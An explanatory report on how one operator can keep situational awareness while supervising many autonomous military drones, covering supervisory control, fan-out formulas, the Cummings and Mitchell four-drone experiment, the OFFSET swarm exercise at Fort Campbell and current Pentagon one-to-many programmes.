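# Situational awareness when one operator supervises many autonomous military vehicles

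## What the operator needs to know about the machines and the battlefield

Situational awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. Military aircrews have valued it since the First World War, as the engineering psychologist Mica Endsley noted in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994), and air traffic controllers, power station operators and fire commanders depend on it too. A person who supervises several autonomous military vehicles has more to keep track of than a pilot, who follows one aircraft and its surroundings. The supervisor must understand the battlefield, which they see mostly through the vehicles' sensors. They must also know where each vehicle is, what it is about to do, and how its software has interpreted the battlefield.

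When Drury, Riek and Rackliffe (2006) studied drone operators in *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness*, most drones had a team on the ground, and flying several at once was rare. By late 2026 that ratio is reversing, because armed forces are buying too many uncrewed vehicles to give each its own operator. The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, and the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme are both based on one person directing several machines. *Solutions for Scalable Situational Awareness in Remote Autonomous Systems*, by Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues, describes a US research programme aimed at having up to 250 air and ground vehicles work together in a city, and Ukrainian attacks that launch large numbers of commercial drones at once. It also finds that most military systems still need a good deal of human control. Fewer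 people per vehicle therefore have to do the supervision that is still needed.

Suppose one operator is supervising six drones that are watching a stretch of road. A truck drives past with a long load under a tarpaulin, and drone 4 classifies the truck as a missile launcher. Each of the other five drones has a poor view of the truck, cannot see it, or has classified it as an ordinary truck. The operator has a map, six video feeds, a list of alerts and perhaps a minute to decide whether to act.

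### Supervisory control and workload

The operator in this example exercises supervisory control over the drones rather than flying them. This means setting goals for automated machines, monitoring them and stepping in when needed. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes two kinds of computer in a chain. One is with the human and handles goals, plans and warnings in human terms. The others are with the machinery and run the fast loop of sensing and correcting. The supervisor plans, instructs the low-level computers, monitors what they do, notices when a task fails or finishes, intervenes in emergencies, and learns from experience. In the road watch, the operator decides which stretches matter, assigns drones to them, follows progress, and takes over or re-tasks a drone when something goes wrong.

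Sheridan also noted that limited bandwidth or a time delay usually separates the two kinds of computer. The operator's display therefore shows less detailed and slightly older data than a drone has on board.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO report on supervising uncrewed vehicles, Draper and van Breda (2012) expected future vehicles to make some decisions without consulting the operator or the mission plan. The operator would also have to judge quickly whether those decisions were good. If drone 4 leaves its post to follow the supposed launcher, the operator first has to work out why it moved.

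All of this adds to workload, the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task uses. That capacity is small. In *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness*, Pew reviewed experiments in which people only had to detect or recognise simple signals. Doing even two such tasks at once could reduce their sensitivity or slow them down, and switching between unrelated subjects took measurable effort. He illustrated these effects with a Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit. Air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist before they had verified the flaps. The crew then faced confusion over the taxiway, a change of runway, late weather information and a windshear alert. They took off with the flaps unset and mistook the resulting trouble for windshear because they had windshear in mind.

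*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on awareness. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six professional pilots near those limits as they supervised simulated building inspections with fleets of up to 15 drones. The pilots maintained awareness with five to ten drones, but with more they tended to stop following the fleet and wait for alerts. The sample was small, and that range is probably too high for a battlefield, where targets may hide or shoot back.

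Endsley warned in 1994 that automation may increase the need for awareness, because people who no longer work actively with information are less likely to keep up with it, and then struggle to monitor the process or take it over.

### The three levels of situational awareness

The standard account of situational awareness comes from Endsley's 1995 paper, though she had written the definition in the late 1980s. The account divides it into three levels. Psychologists still disagree about whether situational awareness is a single thing, but the levels are a convenient way to list what a supervisor has to know.

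Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements. The operator notices a long vehicle moving south at about 40 km/h, sees that drone 4 has labelled it a missile launcher, and sees that drone 6 is low on battery.

Level 2 is comprehension, where the operator combines those items and understands what they mean for their goals. The vehicle is keeping pace with civilian traffic and has no escort. There is little evidence for the label, because drone 4 has an almost head-on view of the vehicle. Drone 6 covers the stretch that the vehicle will enter next.

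At level 3, projection, the operator predicts that the vehicle will reach a junction two kilometres away in three minutes. By then drone 6 will have turned back, and if drone 4 follows the vehicle off the main road, two stretches will be left unwatched.

Endsley observed that a novice may match an expert at level 1 and fall far short at level 2, so a display that shows every fact secures only the first level. In studies of fire commanders that she cites, experts seldom compared options. They classified the situation, and the classification determined their response. A wrong classification can therefore lead to a wrong action even when the rule is sound. Endsley explained the case of the USS *Vincennes* this way. The American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. The rule was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. By her account,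 the decision-makers applied the rule to a false picture of the situation, formed from confusing identification signals and poor information on the aircraft's changes in altitude.

Her definition speaks of "elements in the environment", and Drury and colleagues found this too broad to be useful for drones. An operator might know exactly where a drone is over the ground and have no idea that it is about to hit another one. Does that operator have good situational awareness? They proposed asking about nine things separately:

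- which aircraft is which
- where each is relative to the ground, terrain, targets and other aircraft
- where each will be shortly
- the weather around it
- its health
- the logic it follows
- its mission
- its progress on that mission
- how far to trust the information on all of these

With six drones that makes 54 items, nearly all of them changing, and the question of separation alone covers 15 pairs of aircraft.

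The researchers tried the list on ten incidents from a course in which seven US Air Force trainees learned to fly the Desert Hawk, a seven-pound battery-powered drone. Five involved poor knowledge of where the aircraft was relative to the ground or to another aircraft. In three, the trainee did not understand the aircraft's logic. One drone kept circling instead of flying on to its last waypoints, and its operator did not realise it was stuck. The cases come from beginners and were picked because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often such errors happen. But they show that an operator can lose track of the machine without being confused about the battlefield.

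### What a vehicle's world model contains

An autonomous vehicle cannot plan from raw sensor signals alone. It keeps a world model, a stored account of its own position, its surroundings, the objects in them and what they are likely to do. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS*, set out a detailed version for the US Army's experimental ground vehicles. Current drones differ in their software, but the ingredients are much the same. For drone 4 they would include:

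- its own position, speed, fuel or battery state and faults
- a map of the road, the terrain and any areas it must avoid
- a track for each object, which is a running record of position, speed, identity and the uncertainty of each
- a classification for each track, such as truck, bus or missile launcher
- predictions of where each object will go, and of what the sensors should pick up next
- the current plan

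Albus and colleagues assign planning to a separate part of the software, which tests candidate plans on the world model and picks the best. A supervisor has reason to consider the world model and the plan together, because errors in the model affect the vehicle's movements through the plan.

The model stays current through a cycle. The software predicts what the sensors should report, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the difference to correct the model. The difficulty lies in what arrives. Sensors do not measure the state of the world directly; they pick up effects of it. Albus and colleagues write this as

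y = H(x, u, η)

where y is the sensor signal, x the true state of the world, u the vehicle's own action (turning the camera, say) and η noise. The vehicle has y and needs x. But quite different states can produce nearly the same signal. A launch tube and a bundle of pipes under a tarpaulin may look alike from the front at two kilometres, and then the software has to choose between them on slight evidence. Its choice can also colour the next look, since the predictions help to set the filters and templates that process later images.

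People often say that a drone "believes" the truck is a launcher, meaning that its world model labels the truck as a launcher and its software will plan accordingly.

### Why six drones hold more than six pictures

In the architecture that Albus and colleagues describe, every control unit keeps its own model and exchanges information with its neighbours. The unit that runs a single vehicle uses a map of about 500 metres, plans a minute ahead and replans every five seconds. The unit above it, which coordinates several vehicles, uses a map of about two kilometres, plans ten minutes ahead and replans about once a minute. So the six drones have at least six models, plus a group model and whatever version the operator's ground station displays.

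The drones' models can disagree without any fault in the software. Drone 2 passed the truck from the side and recorded pipes. Drone 4 has only the front view. Drone 5 last saw the vehicle four minutes ago, before a bend, and still predicts its position from an old speed. Exchanging data reduces these differences, but Jagarlamudi and colleagues note that an enemy can jam the links, and that remote or contested areas delay transmission even without jamming. Data fusion, which combines several reports into one estimate, can reconcile the models once the data arrive.

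Displays can disagree even when there is only one aircraft. In the Desert Hawk training, the camera display and the control display for one aircraft showed different altitudes, and one or both showed the wrong GPS status. Observers saw many incidents of this kind. The trainees could not tell where the aircraft was, whether it was working properly, or how far it had got.

### Three kinds of mismatch

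A mismatch can arise between any two of three things: ground truth (what is actually the case), the world model, and the operator's picture of both the battlefield and the machines.

- **The machine is wrong about the world.** Drone 4 has recorded a launcher, and the vehicle is a truck.
- **The operator is wrong about the world.** The operator thinks the vehicle is a launcher, whatever the drones have recorded.
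- **The operator is wrong about the machine.** The operator thinks drone 4 has recorded a truck, when it has recorded a launcher.

The root of this scheme is in Sheridan's 1984 report, which separated two properties that people easily run together. What he called knowledge is only how specific a belief is. With n possible states and a probability pᵢ on each, it is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no idea at all:

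K = log₂ n − Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Nothing in this formula refers to the truth. For that Sheridan used calibration, the correspondence between one model and another, where the other may be the truth or may be what a second person or computer holds. One of his measures is relative entropy,

C = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where q is the reference. A larger C means a worse match.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the vehicle is a truck, but the drones have to consider four possibilities: truck, launcher, bus and tanker. Drone 2 gives 85% to truck, drone 4 gives 85% to launcher, and both give 5% to each of the other three types. Both score the same on knowledge, 1.15 bits out of a possible 2, but measured against the truth, drone 2 is off by 0.23 bits and drone 4 by 4.32. If the display shows each label with its confidence, the operator sees "85%" twice and cannot tell from the figure which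 drone to doubt.

Sheridan also noted that C becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to the true state. No amount of further evidence can then correct the model through ordinary updating. A classifier with no category for a truck carrying pipes has much the same problem when it is shown one.

The same measure applies between operator and machine, without reference to the truth. If the operator assumes that drone 4's record looks like drone 2's, their idea of drone 4 is off by about 3.3 bits, even though they are right about the truck. In practice, nobody can measure an operator's probabilities this precisely. Sheridan's later essay *Automation* called the art of inferring people's mental models "still very primitive".

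An operator may also fail to notice that the software uses a term differently. Sheridan distinguished doubt about which state is true from vagueness about what a term covers. An operator and a drone may both describe a vehicle as "near the village" when the software applies the term out to two kilometres and the operator has only the last few houses in mind.

Ideally, human and machine would share one picture of the environment and mission, and each would understand the other as well as the other understands itself. *Autonomous Horizons*, a US Air Force study (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), calls this "exceedingly unlikely in all but the most trivial of situations". It would also lead to a regress, since the operator's model of the drone would have to include the drone's model of the operator, and so on. Zacharias and colleagues expected practical systems to stop at one layer. Designers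 therefore have to decide which differences between the human's and the machine's understanding the operator can safely leave alone.

### Which combinations are dangerous

Because the mismatches can occur separately, even a single drone and a choice between "truck" and "launcher" produce eight combinations. In the table, the vehicle really is a truck.

| Drone 4's record | Operator's view of the vehicle | Operator knows what drone 4 has recorded | Operator is mistaken about what drone 4 has recorded |
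|---|---|---|---|
| Right: truck | Right: truck | Safe | Mostly harmless: the operator spends time on an error that does not exist |
| Wrong: launcher | Right: truck | Recoverable, if the operator corrects the label before the drones act on it | Dangerous: the operator sees no reason to step in |
| Right: truck | Wrong: launcher | Recoverable if the disagreement prompts a second look, dangerous if the operator overrules the drone | Dangerous: the operator assumes that the drone's record confirms the error |
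| Wrong: launcher | Wrong: launcher | Most dangerous: agreement looks like confirmation | Dangerous, though the apparent disagreement may prompt a check |

The second row is the case that autonomy makes worse. A wrong label in a remotely piloted drone's software does little harm if the pilot knows better, because the pilot does the flying. But an autonomous drone acts on the label, so it may follow the truck, call two neighbouring drones off their stretches of road, and pass the track to other units as a launcher, while the operator, who has correctly identified a truck, attends to something else.

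The same table applies if the vehicle is a launcher and the wrong label is "truck". A joint error is then even harder to notice, because a truck raises no alert and the operator has no reason to look.

How often the drone and the operator both misidentify a vehicle depends on where the operator gets information. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone misidentifies 5% of vehicles, and the operator, looking independently at good video, also misidentifies 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same vehicle 0.25% of the time. If the operator has no time to watch the video and relies on the drone's label, the operator will repeat all of the drone's errors, and the rate rises to 5%.

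## Estimating how many vehicles one person can supervise

Whether the operator on the road watch has time to check drone 4's label against the video depends on how many other drones need attention. Experiments alone don't settle how many vehicles one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) lists simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles, under various levels of autonomy. A range that wide is little help for deciding how many operators to train, so researchers have tried to calculate the limit from the time each vehicle requires.

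### The fan-out formula

Fan-out (FO) is the number of vehicles one person can supervise while each stays at an acceptable level of performance. The usual formula, which roboticists first proposed for ground robots, uses two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance drops below that level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up, including the time to work out what is wrong.

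Each vehicle therefore goes through a cycle of length NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for IT of that. If the operator moves straight from one vehicle to the next, the number of vehicles that fit into a cycle is

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The "+ 1" is the vehicle that the operator is dealing with while the others run alone. Suppose each drone on the road watch can run alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. While the first drone runs alone, the operator can attend to nine others and return to the first just as it needs attention again. Fan-out is therefore 9/1 + 1 = 10.

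The estimate depends heavily on what performance counts as acceptable. A drone that only has to stay over its stretch of road may manage for nine minutes without attention. If it also has to label vehicles correctly, its neglect time ends at the first wrong label, which could come after thirty seconds. If each interaction takes one minute, the fan-out is ten for navigation but only 1.5 for identification. A quoted fan-out therefore means little without a list of the failures counted.

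Neglect time can end suddenly, as when an engine or a sensor fails, or gradually. Cummings and Mitchell give the example of an inertial navigation system that slowly drifts. Gradual decline is probably worse for a supervisor, because no visible event marks it.

At a fan-out of ten, the operator in the example never stops working. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Busy time includes looking and thinking as well as pressing buttons. Each drone takes 10% of the operator's time, so a 70% limit allows seven drones. Their own experiment did not test that threshold, so it is best to treat it as a rule of thumb.

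### Adding the time that vehicles spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell dropped that assumption by adding wait time (WT), the time a vehicle spends needing attention before the operator notices it or gets to it:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time is added to interaction time in the denominator because the vehicle's performance stays below the acceptable level until the operator has finished. If each drone on the road watch waits 2 minutes before getting its minute of attention, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

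That wait comes from queueing and from loss of situational awareness. Queueing happens because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. If drones 2 and 5 need new routes at the same time, drone 5 waits until the operator has finished with drone 2. Loss of situational awareness causes a wait when the operator is free but hasn't noticed that drone 5 needs a new route. Total wait time for a mission is the sum of all the queueing delays and all the periods of unawareness. Time the operator spends thinking about a problem they have already picked up counts as interaction.

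Drones can wait a long time for an operator who is not very busy. Suppose each of four drones follows a twelve-minute cycle: nine minutes operating alone, two waiting for the operator and one with the operator. The operator then works for four minutes in every twelve, or 33% of the time. Someone who looked only at busy time would conclude that the operator could supervise several more drones.

Queueing is the easier part to calculate. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times vary randomly (exponentially), with averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute. It assumes the operator notices every request immediately and handles requests in the order they arrive. The last column shows what the extended formula would predict from the wait found in a trial with that many drones.

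| Drones in the trial | Time the operator is busy | Average queue per request | Fan-out predicted from that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds | 7.6 |
| 6 | 56% | 43 seconds | 6.2 |
| 8 | 71% | 1 minute 15 seconds | 5.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes 1 second | 4.0 |

Ten drones would therefore produce about the two-minute wait in the worked example through queueing alone, even with a perfectly attentive operator. The table also shows a weakness in the method, which is that its estimate depends on how many drones are in the trial. A trial with four drones gives an estimate of seven or eight, a trial with ten gives an estimate of four, and the estimate matches the number in the trial only at about six. Because wait time depends on team size, a designer can't safely apply a wait time measured on a small team to a large one.

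The formula arguably gives too much weight to queues as well. While drone 5 is waiting, the operator is working on drone 2, and the formula counts that minute twice, once as drone 2's interaction and once as drone 5's wait. A two-minute queue may be acceptable for ten drones filming an empty road, but it could mean losing a drone that is flying towards an air defence battery. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. A specification probably needs to include the longest tolerable wait as well as the number of vehicles.

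No comparable model exists for the waits caused by lost awareness. Cummings and Mitchell expected them to last from seconds to minutes, and noted that awareness can fail under high workload, when tasks compete for attention, and under low workload, when the operator is bored. The waits also depend on what the vehicle can report about itself. Drone 6's low battery triggers an alert, but Drone 4's wrong label doesn't, because the drone's software hasn't registered an error, so the wait lasts until somebody happens to look.

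### The four-drone experiment

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which one person supervised four identical drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The participant changed the plans when threats or targets changed, armed and fired weapons, and answered questions from a simulated superior officer. Of the twelve participants, nine were officers or in officer training and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones professionally. Each had 90 to 120 minutes of training and then two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with thirteen.

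Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation:

- **Manual:** a text table of targets, deadlines and arrival times, with a column showing the next expected action.
- **Passive:** the same information as a colour-coded timeline covering the next 15 minutes.
- **Active:** the timeline, plus software that highlighted periods when several drones would need attention together and recommended schedule changes.
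- **Superactive:** the timeline, plus software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This is management by exception.

Lost awareness caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35 seconds of queueing and 82 seconds of interaction. Lost awareness made up 63% of the combined time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, a participant forgot to arm and fire, which left a drone circling over its target, or let a drone fly into a threat area without redirecting it.

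When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of automation. They plotted the capacity at each level but did not give vehicle counts. The fall was 36% with superactive support and most likely 67% with active support, where they reported that participants were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had. In the road-watch example, which starts from ten drones, a 36% fall corresponds to a wait of 40 seconds per request and a 67% fall to a wait of nearly three minutes.

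Active support performed poorly, although the researchers had expected it to keep people involved and so keep unawareness low. Participants with nothing urgent to do became absorbed in removing every bottleneck that the software predicted. Accepting one recommendation sometimes created another conflict, which led to more adjustments while the drones needed attention. In the harder session, drones supervised with active support spent significantly more time waiting unnoticed than those supervised with superactive support, and as much time in queues as those supervised with only the text table.

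The comparison between automation levels is weak. Only three of the twelve participants worked at each level, so one unusually good or bad operator could change the order, and the overall effect of automation level on unnoticed waiting was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). The finding that unnoticed waiting outweighed queueing is more reliable, since the share of unnoticed waiting did not differ significantly between levels.

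Its size is less certain, because Cummings and Mitchell assumed participants were unaware whenever a drone needed attention and they were doing nothing. Someone silently thinking about the right drone before clicking on it would have counted as unaware. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which shortened the drones' neglect times without making people think faster. Real missions at the same level of difficulty might therefore allow more drones.

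Capacity estimates also leave out some of the most serious errors. In their technical report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that management by exception gave the best performance on several measures but also led drones to destroy more friendly targets. Those drones had not waited for anyone, so a capacity figure based on neglect, interaction and wait times can improve even as these errors increase.

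### When one command serves many vehicles

The fan-out formula assumes that vehicles are identical and independent, which will be true of few military fleets. Under this assumption, every vehicle has the same needs, each needs the operator's attention separately, and a problem with one doesn't make a problem with another more likely.

Group commands break the link between the number of vehicles and the number of interactions. An operator who calls a play, a named manoeuvre that the vehicles carry out among themselves, might send ten drones to search a village with the effort that one drone used to take. If g is the size of each group, then

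vehicles supervised = g × (NT/IT + 1)

With groups of ten, and the same 9 minutes and 1 minute per group, the operator's ten drones become a hundred.

That result holds only if the operator never has to help an individual drone. Suppose that in every cycle two drones in each group get stuck and need a minute each. The interaction time per group rises from one minute to three and fan-out falls from ten groups to four, so the operator can supervise forty drones instead of a hundred. For large teams, how often vehicles drop out of the group's plan and need individual help may matter more than the number of vehicles.

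Independence can also fail in the other direction, when a dropped radio link or rising wind means many vehicles need attention at once. If ten drones lose their routes together and each takes a minute to fix, the last one waits nine minutes. The average wait is four and a half minutes, compared with two minutes based on the queueing table above.

Mixed fleets add a further delay. Ground robots, drones and boats fail in different ways, so an operator who switches from one type to another has to recall how the new one behaves before working out what is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell call the time this takes reorientation time. Their software recorded when a participant turned to another drone, but not when the participant understood its situation, so they could not measure reorientation time even with four drones of one type.

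### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best test of group commands outside the laboratory is the last field exercise of OFFSET, an urban swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title with "Yes!" At first glance, the pessimistic estimates from four simulated drones appear too low by a factor of more than twenty.

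The swarm consisted of small, cheap ground robots and drones. Before each mission the team wrote a plan in phases. One person, the swarm commander, started the phases through a virtual-reality model of the town and added orders, such as to survey a building. Software chose suitable vehicles, planned their routes and replaced drones that were low on battery. On 16 November the opening plan contained eight such orders, each for several vehicles. In the next 35 minutes the commander deployed 74 physical vehicles, many more than once.

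The exercise shows that one person can send out about a hundred vehicles in a shift, including simulated ones, but it doesn't show one person following a hundred physical vehicles at once. Later that day the swarm gained 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some real and some simulated, over the rest of the shift. The team planned for more than a hundred physical vehicles in only two of the shifts with workload data. On 17 November, mobile network failures kept the planned 118 on the ground for the first hour and a half, apart from a test flight of two, and the team then restarted with 81 physical vehicles. On 18 November the team set out 140, but two commanders shared them.

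There were only two commanders, and they also had advantages that a soldier might not have. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the team since 2017 and used the interface three to eight hours a week. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed on the orders. DARPA marked enemies, civilians and bombs with printed codes that the vehicles' cameras could read easily, so the commander seldom had to wonder whether a vehicle had misidentified something. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary image recognition, which produces false identifications and confidence levels, might raise workload.

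Conditions were otherwise harder than in any laboratory. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, in a command post so cold that the commanders kept the hand controllers inside their clothes. Gusts reached 28 miles an hour during one shift, and drones fell from the sky. Trained people completed missions under these conditions, which is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, at least with a detailed plan and a capable support team.

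### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, using a method that Adams had led the development of. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%, though they report 3.2%) reached the overload threshold of 60 out of 100. Yet they write in the abstract that workload crossed the threshold "frequently".

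Both statements are defensible, because the percentage describes total time in overload and "frequently" describes how often overload occurred. At five seconds each, the 377 overload estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. They occurred in clusters during eight of the twelve shifts. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, while distinguished visitors watched, 16.2% of the estimates were in overload. The longest unbroken stretch of overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. One commander accounted for 263 of the 377 estimates.

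For a military operator, clusters of demands matter more than the average workload. Several calm hours earlier in the day do little to help an operator who is overloaded for four minutes just as the drones make contact with an enemy.

The number of vehicles doesn't explain the periods of highest workload. The four-minute overload occurred while the network was failing and the commander was trying to give orders to a swarm that the team had just restarted with 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, the same commander was directing more than a hundred simulated vehicles, which cannot get stuck, and workload stayed mostly in the normal range. The highest reading on 16 November came while the commander was trying to establish which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those flying home had finished their task or been knocked out. A later overload of more than three and a half minutes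 had a similar cause, as the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active. Much of the effort in these cases went into finding out what the vehicles were doing.

Both commanders also reported that choosing individual vehicles by hand increased their workload. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic assignment and had to pick vehicles themselves. On one occasion, this meant selecting only simulated drones from a launch area where people were working near the real ones, and a mistake could have endangered those people. As in the calculation with groups of ten, the problem is that the hundred-vehicle figure depends on the operator rarely having to think about an individual vehicle.

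There are also reasons to doubt the 3.2% itself. The commanders' headset could not track their eyes, so Adams and colleagues did not measure visual load. They instead used an average value from a model of one person supervising one large uncrewed aircraft. That value stayed the same however many vehicles were on the display, even though the two commanders attributed 35% and 20% of the overall workload to vision. The noise meter also failed for most of the exercise, and they replaced the missing readings with random values drawn from the good ones.

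These gaps matter because the estimates were sometimes close to the threshold. During the visitors' 35 minutes, the average was 54.85. If the true visual load had added five more points, roughly half of that period would have counted as overload. Stress pushed the estimates up instead, because it raises heart rate and breathing. On 16 November it seems to have made the commander's physical workload look much higher than it was. Both commanders also tended to rate their own workload below the estimates, and one did not recall ever being overloaded enough to hurt performance. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 3.2%.

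The study did not measure situational awareness. About every ten minutes an experimenter asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue, but no one asked where the vehicles were, what they had found or what they would do next. The paper also reports no wait times. The only evidence on awareness comes from remarks and incidents. One commander recalled that the team was sometimes "flying blind" because position data lagged by half a minute or more, and that it kept giving orders although neither the commander's display nor the software that assigned vehicles had an accurate record of where the vehicles were.

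For this reason OFFSET doesn't refute the four-drone experiment. Cummings and Mitchell studied how long vehicles wait for someone to notice that they need help, and found that this wait limits how many vehicles one person can supervise even when that person has time to spare, whereas Adams and colleagues studied how hard the commander was working. A commander with normal workload may have understood the swarm well, or may have stopped following most of it, as the pilots in the *FleetScape* study tended to do with more than ten drones. Losing track of some vehicles may be acceptable if they only have to search and report, but is much less so if any one of them could pass on a wrong label that leads to an attack.

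### When the number of vehicles changes

Most of these estimates assume a constant number of vehicles. On a battlefield the number changes as the enemy shoots drones down, batteries run out and reinforcements arrive. At Fort Campbell the mock enemy knocked out a large part of the first wave within minutes.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether a change in the number of drones itself affects people. Volunteers watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their own workload from 1 to 7. The first study had 16 people and used 4 to 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two between clips. The second had 18 people and used 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to sixteen.

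After a small increase in swarm size, people generally rated the workload as equal to or lower than when the swarm had been the new size throughout. After a small decrease, they rated it as equal or higher, as if some of the strain from the larger swarm remained. Accuracy hardly changed. When the size changed by eight, the workload differences began to disappear, but accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues think a large change makes people start afresh, and several participants described big increases as stressful or disorienting.

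They suggest adding vehicles gradually and using large changes to clear leftover strain. The advice about large changes seems sound only for reductions, since a large increase lowered accuracy. In the road watch, an operator who takes over six more drones from a colleague should therefore get them a few at a time where the situation allows.

The evidence is preliminary. The effects were modest, the paper reports no significance tests, and the participants were online volunteers who watched short clips and gave no orders, not trained operators on a long mission. As Hunt and colleagues point out, software could detect a missing drone, and a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. Still, the results are a reason to include losses and reinforcements in any trial that sets a limit on team size. An operator who copes with twelve drones from the start of a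 session may do worse when the number jumps from four to twelve.

### One-to-many programmes in late 2026

The US military is reorganising around large uncrewed fleets before it has published a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put all the department's uncrewed and autonomous programmes under one joint manager. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It should begin work late in 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the preparations (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

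The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, the programme most directly relevant to fan-out, is software meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit runs the programme with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and in January it opened a competition with up to $100 million in awards. In the launch notice (DIU, 2026), the group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, asked for systems that take plain-language orders specifying the desired effect, constraints, timing and priorities. The competition has increasingly difficult stages, and companies must complete each one before entering the next.

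Plain-language orders should shorten the part of interaction time spent on menus and waypoints. They do less to shorten the time it takes to notice and understand a problem, which was the larger delay in the four-drone experiment. They could even lengthen it if the software interprets an order differently from how the operator meant it and the difference shows only in what the vehicles do. Donovan seems to have had this in mind, since he also required that the human always understand what the system is doing and why.

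The department reported progress on 19 November. Its announcement, as carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes software that reduces workload and lets operators "task, manage and understand" vehicles of different types. It doesn't state how many vehicles one operator handled, how long the vehicles waited for attention, or how well the operators knew what the vehicles were doing. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

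## Deciding which sensor data reach the operator

Twelve drones filming around the clock produce 288 hours of video a day. Watching all of it, with one feed per viewer, would take 36 eight-hour shifts. One operator supervising all twelve drones sees only a small part of what they record. Software or a colleague may choose that part, or the operator may choose it by opening one of the twelve feeds.

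Large surveillance systems collect far more data than analysts can review. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the think tank CSIS to the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had more cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some footage went unreviewed. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Ritters reported in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (2026) that Ukraine's archive of combat drone video holds more than two million hours and grows by over five terabytes a day. One person watching eight hours a day, with no days off, would need about 685 years to watch the existing archive.

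### Link, computing and attention

Sensor data must pass through a radio link, a computer and a person before they can affect a decision, and each can handle only a limited amount. If each drone's compressed video takes 5 megabits a second, twelve drones need 60, which a long-range or jammed link may not be able to carry. Computing power limits how many frames the software can examine, and a small drone has little room for processors or the batteries to run them.

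Computing power is also scarce on the ground. In 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said Maven had slowed down because its users had multiplied while its computing power stayed at the 2017 level. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency later kept up with demand by buying capacity and making its models more efficient. In September 2026 Pentagon research official James Mazol still called computing "one of our biggest challenges" (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

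Engineers can relieve the limits on link capacity and processing speed, but doing so usually sends more material to an operator who has no more attention to give it. A detection report with a time, position, label and confidence might need 200 bytes, so a link could carry about 3,000 reports in place of one second of one drone's video. A faster processor can examine more frames and so find more objects to report.

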